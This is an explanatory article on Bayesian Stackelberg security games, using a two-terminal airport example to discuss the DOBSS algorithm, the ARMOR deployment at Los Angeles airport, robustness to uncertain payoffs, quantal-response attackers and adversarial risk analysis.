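A defender can plan for several kinds of attacker at once by assigning each a probability. Airport police might estimate that an attacker has a 20% chance of being a well-funded terrorist and an 80% chance of being an amateur. Each possibility is an *attacker type*, a description of what an attacker wants and can do. The police then work out what each type would do in response to each possible plan, instead of estimating the probability of an attack on a particular terminal. This avoids the mistake in the two-warehouse example.

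### Committing to a plan the attacker can see

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a plan, and the other sees it and responds. *Better Security via Randomization*, a set of slides by Tambe and Ordonez about a project at Los Angeles International Airport, gives an example with two terminals and enough police to cover one. Each cell lists the police's payoff first and the attacker's second.

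| | Attack on terminal 1 | Attack on terminal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Police cover terminal 1 | 5, −4 | −1, 3 |
| Police cover terminal 2 | −5, 5 | 2, −1 |

Suppose the police cover terminal 1 with probability $x$. The attacker watches long enough to learn $x$, but cannot tell where the police will be on a given day. On average, attacking terminal 1 is worth $5-9x$ to the attacker, and attacking terminal 2 is worth $4x-1$. These are equal at $x = 6/13$, or about 46%.

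If the police cover terminal 1 less than 6/13 of the time, the attacker goes there and the police get $10x-5$, which is below $-5/13$. If they cover it more than 6/13 of the time, the attacker goes to terminal 2 and the police get $2-3x$, which falls as $x$ rises. Their best plan is therefore to cover terminal 1 6/13 of the time. This gives them 8/13, or about 0.62, if the attacker, who is then indifferent, picks terminal 2. Theorists usually assume that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender prefers, because the police could cover terminal 1 very slightly more often and make terminal 2 the better target.

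Announcing the plan helps the police here because it steers every attack to terminal 2. If both sides had to choose without seeing the other's plan, the police would still cover terminal 1 with probability 6/13 in equilibrium, but the attacker would choose terminal 1 with probability 3/13 and the police would get only 5/13. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) gives a similar example, in which a player who would get 2 in a simultaneous game can get 3.5 by publicly committing to choose between two options with equal probability.

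### A second type of attacker

Now suppose that a share $s$ of possible attackers would attack terminal 1 whatever the police do, perhaps because of a grudge against an airline there. If $x$ is at least 6/13, the police get on average

$$(1-s)(2-3x) + s(10x-5).$$

This falls as $x$ rises if $s$ is below 3/13, or about 23%, and rises with $x$ if $s$ is above that. So when $s$ passes 23%, the best plan switches from covering terminal 1 less than half the time to always covering it. The table gives the police's average payoff from these two plans and from a third, which covers terminal 1 with probability 7/13.

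| True share that always attacks terminal 1 | Cover terminal 1 with probability 6/13 | Always cover terminal 1 | Cover terminal 1 with probability 7/13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.62 | −1.00 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.52 | −0.40 | 0.38 |
| 23% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| 100% | −0.38 | 5.00 | 0.38 |

Raising the estimate of $s$ from 22% to 24% changes the plan completely, but the two plans are almost equally good if the true share is close to 23%. Large errors reduce the payoff much more. If the police believe that $s$ is 30% when no such attackers exist, they always cover terminal 1, every attack comes at terminal 2, and their payoff is −1 instead of 0.62.

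The third plan is never the best one for police who know $s$, but it gives them 5/13 wherever the attack comes, so they don't need to know $s$. (It is the plan that the minimax theorem recommends against an opponent who only wants to hurt the police.)

A game with several attacker types is a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*. Let $\pi_\ell$ be the prior, the probability that the defender assigns to type $\ell$. Let $x_i$ be the probability of defensive option $i$, and let $R^\ell_{ij}$ and $C^\ell_{ij}$ be the payoffs to the defender and to an attacker of type $\ell$ who attacks target $j$. The defender solves

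$$\max_x \sum_\ell \pi_\ell \sum_i x_i\, R^\ell_{i\,j_\ell(x)}, \qquad j_\ell(x) \in \arg\max_j \sum_i x_i\, C^\ell_{ij}.$$

Here $j_\ell(x)$ is the target that an attacker of type $\ell$ prefers under plan $x$. Each type has its own response, and the prior only determines the weight of each response.

### Computing the best plan

With a single type of attacker, the defender can take each target in turn, find the best plan that makes that target the attacker's favourite, and keep the best of these plans. Each step is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly. With several types, this method has to consider every combination of favourites. If there are eight targets, four types have 4,096 combinations and ten types have over a billion.

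In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that the problem with several types of attacker is NP-hard. A method that solved every case efficiently would also solve thousands of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. The proof doesn't rule out fast solutions for the cases that arise in practice.

Paruchuri and colleagues developed an algorithm called DOBSS that avoids listing the combinations. For each type and target, it adds a variable $q^\ell_j$, which is 1 if the type attacks that target and 0 otherwise, and requires

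$$0 \le a^\ell - \sum_i x_i\, C^\ell_{ij} \le (1-q^\ell_j)\,M,$$

where $a^\ell$ is the most that type $\ell$ can get under the plan and $M$ is a very large number. The left-hand inequality ensures that no target pays the attacker more than $a^\ell$. The right-hand one forces the chosen target to pay exactly $a^\ell$ and has no effect on the others. After one more substitution, which replaces each product of $x_i$ and $q^\ell_j$ with a new variable, every formula is linear, and standard software can find the exact optimum.

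The largest problem at the Los Angeles airport had 784 possible deployments of police dogs and four attacker types with eight options each. Jain, Pita and colleagues report in *Bayesian Stackelberg Games and Their Application for Security* that DOBSS solved it in about 80 seconds, while the older method could not handle more than two attacker types in 20 minutes.

### The Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, the airport's police began using ARMOR, a program based on DOBSS, to choose where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport. From November, ARMOR also assigned dog patrols to terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the police had previously alternated their checkpoints, so that one open one day would be closed the next. Anyone who watched for a few days could have learned the pattern.

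ARMOR needed estimates of how much traffic each road carried, how much damage an attack by that road would do, how much attackers would mind being caught, and how likely each type of attacker was. Officers could force or forbid a checkpoint if they had specific intelligence, and the program warned them if their changes departed too far from the calculated probabilities.

Pita and colleagues first compared ARMOR's plans with plans that gave every option the same probability. With one checkpoint and two attacker types at 10% and 90%, ARMOR's plan scored −1.72 and the uniform plan −2.11. On one day's figures, three dog units placed by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six units placed uniformly scored −1.47. These scores are calculated from the same payoffs that ARMOR maximizes, so with equal resources its plan could not have scored lower than the uniform one. The comparison shows how much the weighting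 matters if the payoffs are right, but it does not test whether the payoffs are right.

With two attacker types and two checkpoints, the best plan hardly changed as the prior probability of one type went from 10% to 90%. This is reassuring for those payoffs, but in the two-terminal example the best plan changes abruptly at 23%, so each new application needs its own test.

The police liked the system and made several arrests at its checkpoints, mostly of people bringing weapons to the airport by car. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. The old schedule might have caught the same people. A fall in arrests would have been just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that the checkpoints were deterring criminals or missing them.

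Attacks are too rare to show whether ARMOR works. Suppose the airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average without it. If ARMOR had no effect, there would still be a 61% chance of ten years without an attack. It would take about 60 years without an attack to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. Even then, the attackers might have gone to another airport. *Security Applications* (2009) notes that ideal controlled experiments are often impossible once a system is in use, and that laboratory tests leave out features of the real problem. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) adds that the usual tests in computer science, such as running time and proofs of optimality, may be largely irrelevant to whether such a system reduces risk.

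### Uncertain payoffs

The plan that covers terminal 1 with probability 6/13 leaves the attacker exactly indifferent, so a tiny error in the payoffs can make the plan fail. If the attacker values a successful attack on terminal 1 at 5.1 instead of 5, terminal 1 becomes the better target, and the police get −0.38 instead of 0.62. Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe (2010) found in *Robust Bayesian Methods for Stackelberg Security Games* that standard solutions are very sensitive to such errors. They proposed giving the attacker's payoffs a continuous distribution, which amounts to having infinitely many attacker types.

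Suppose the police think that the attacker's value for terminal 1 is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 6. If they cover terminal 1 with probability $x = 6/13$, half of these attackers prefer terminal 1 and half prefer terminal 2, and the police get 0.12 on average. If they cover terminal 1 half the time instead, nearly every attacker in the range prefers terminal 2, and the police get 0.5. By planning for the whole range, they get only 0.12 less than the 0.62 they could get if they knew the value was exactly 5.

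### Attackers who make mistakes

Attackers may also misjudge their own best option. In the *quantal response* model, an attacker chooses better targets more often but not always. If $U_j$ is the attacker's expected payoff from target $j$, the probability of choosing it is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the attacker chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches the best response.

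At $x = 6/13$ both terminals are worth the same to the attacker, so a quantal attacker splits evenly between them at any $\lambda$, and the police get 0.12. Covering terminal 1 very slightly more often is no longer enough. To send nine out of ten attackers with $\lambda = 1$ to terminal 2, the police have to cover terminal 1 with probability 0.63, which leaves terminal 2 so exposed that an attack there gives them only 0.11. Their best plan against these attackers is to cover terminal 1 with probability about 0.55, which gives them 0.39 on average. They could get 2 against an attacker who chooses at random, and 0.62 against a perfect attacker who breaks ties in their favour, so a moderately confused attacker is the worst of the three for them.

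Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, found the same pattern in simulated computer networks where a defender places decoys among machines with real, published vulnerabilities. Plans designed for a quantal attacker did better than plans designed for a perfect one in all 144 combinations of network, assumed $\lambda$ and true $\lambda$, even when the assumed $\lambda$ was a hundred times too high or too low.

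The size of the gain depended on how much the defender had relied on ties. In one network of 16 machines, the gain was between 0.03 and 0.49 points, compared with losses of about 77. When the same machines were scored on an older severity scale, the plan for a perfect attacker had a predicted loss of 63 but produced a loss of about 80. The plan had nine tied targets, with losses ranging from 63 to 92, and the predicted loss was calculated by assuming that the attacker would choose the one with the smallest loss.

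Rahman and colleagues also tested a single quantal plan against 18 simulated attackers, some of whom followed quite different rules, such as settling for any target that was nearly the best. The plan did better than the standard plan against 12 of them and about equally well against two. Against the other four, who usually or always attacked one predictable target, it did worse by at most 0.24 points. This is good evidence that planning for attackers' mistakes protects against optimistic assumptions about ties and sacrifices little performance. The evidence is weaker for real intruders, because all the networks contained the same eight vulnerabilities and the simulated attackers never learned from experience.

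### Learning which types attack

If attacks are frequent, a defender can learn the prior from them. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, assume that each round's attacker comes from a fixed but unknown distribution over $K$ known types, and that the defender learns the type after each round. With one attacker per round and payoffs between 0 and 1, the defender can keep its regret relative to the best plan for the true distribution to at most order $\sqrt{KT}$ after $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

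For four types, that is about 200 over 10,000 rounds, or 2% of the payoff range per round. Over four rounds it is 4, which is the most the defender could lose. Rangers who find hundreds of poachers' snares every season could learn a prior this way, but airport police can't wait for dozens of attacks. The guarantee also requires each attacker to think only of the current round. A patient attacker might behave like another type for a while to mislead the defender.

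*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not assume a fixed distribution over attacker types. In its model, the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits can change from round to round, and an adversary may choose the changes. The number of targets matters because an attacker who can hit both terminals at once cannot be steered to one of them. If the payoffs in the example are summed across terminals, the best response to such an attacker is always to cover terminal 1.

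Chen and colleagues prove that the defender's regret still grows only like $\sqrt{T}$ when the defender sees just the combined result of each round's attacks. This regret compares the defender's results with those of the best fixed plan. It accounts for how each round's attackers would have responded to that plan, but not for the possibility that different attackers would have turned up later. The defender still needs a complete list of attacker types and their payoffs.

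### Adversarial risk analysis

Some statisticians prefer to model the attacker without a full game. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, combine game theory with the methods of ordinary risk analysis. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial risk analysis*, describe the approach as a decision-theoretic alternative to game theory. It can proceed as follows:

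1. Write down probability distributions for what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and for how the attacker reasons.
2. Draw one possible attacker from these distributions, and work out what that attacker would do against a given defence.
3. Repeat this many times to get a probability for each attack, given that defence.
4. Do the same for every other defence, and choose the one with the best expected result.

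For instance, suppose the police think the attacker values terminal 1 at between 4 and 6. If they cover that terminal 48% of the time, 73% of the attackers they sample from that range will choose terminal 2.

In their 2009 talk *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios, Rios Insua and Banks criticized game theory for assuming that both sides know the structure of the game and share the same prior. This objection matters little when the attacker sees the defender's plan, because the attacker can respond to it without knowing the defender's prior. In that case, game theory and adversarial risk analysis give nearly the same calculation.

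Game theory and adversarial risk analysis differ more when both sides act without seeing each other's choice. The police then have to estimate what the attacker expects them to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks they expect, and so on. Game theory avoids this endless chain by looking for an equilibrium, while adversarial risk analysis requires the analyst to decide how many steps ahead the attacker thinks. The second approach shows more openly what the analyst doesn't know, but it adds another guess.

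### Attackers who are not on the list

The police's expected payoff depends on two kinds of probability. The chance that they cover terminal 1 comes from their own random choice, so they can make it exactly 6/13. The chance that an attacker is of a given type is a belief, and its accuracy depends on the intelligence behind it. The expected payoff is an average over the listed types, and it assumes the listed payoffs and a particular way that attackers respond. It also assumes that somebody attacks, so estimating a yearly risk would require a forecast of how often attacks happen.

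An unlisted attacker who chooses between the same two terminals can do only limited harm. Against any such attacker, the police average at least −0.38 under the 6/13 plan and exactly 0.38 under the 7/13 plan. The police could also add a catch-all type that always does whatever is worst for them. If they give this type a probability below 3/13, the 6/13 plan remains the best. Above 3/13, the 7/13 plan becomes the best, whereas for the attackers with a grudge the best plan jumped to always covering terminal 1.

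No plan in the table limits the harm from an attacker who has an option the table leaves out, such as bombing the car park, or who does more damage than the police thought possible. An attacker may also know more than the model allows. If an insider reveals where the police are each day, the attacker always goes to the other terminal, and the average under the 7/13 plan falls from 0.38 to −2.85.

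*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) treats the attacker's knowledge of the defence as a separate assumption. It plans the placement of intrusion detectors against an intruder who knows exactly where they are, one who knows only the probabilities of their locations, and one who knows nothing. A defender who is unsure which intruder to expect can make each a separate type. The police could likewise make the insider a separate type, which would make random patrols look much worse. If every attacker had inside help, the police could do no better than cover terminal 1 every day and accept a payoff of −1.
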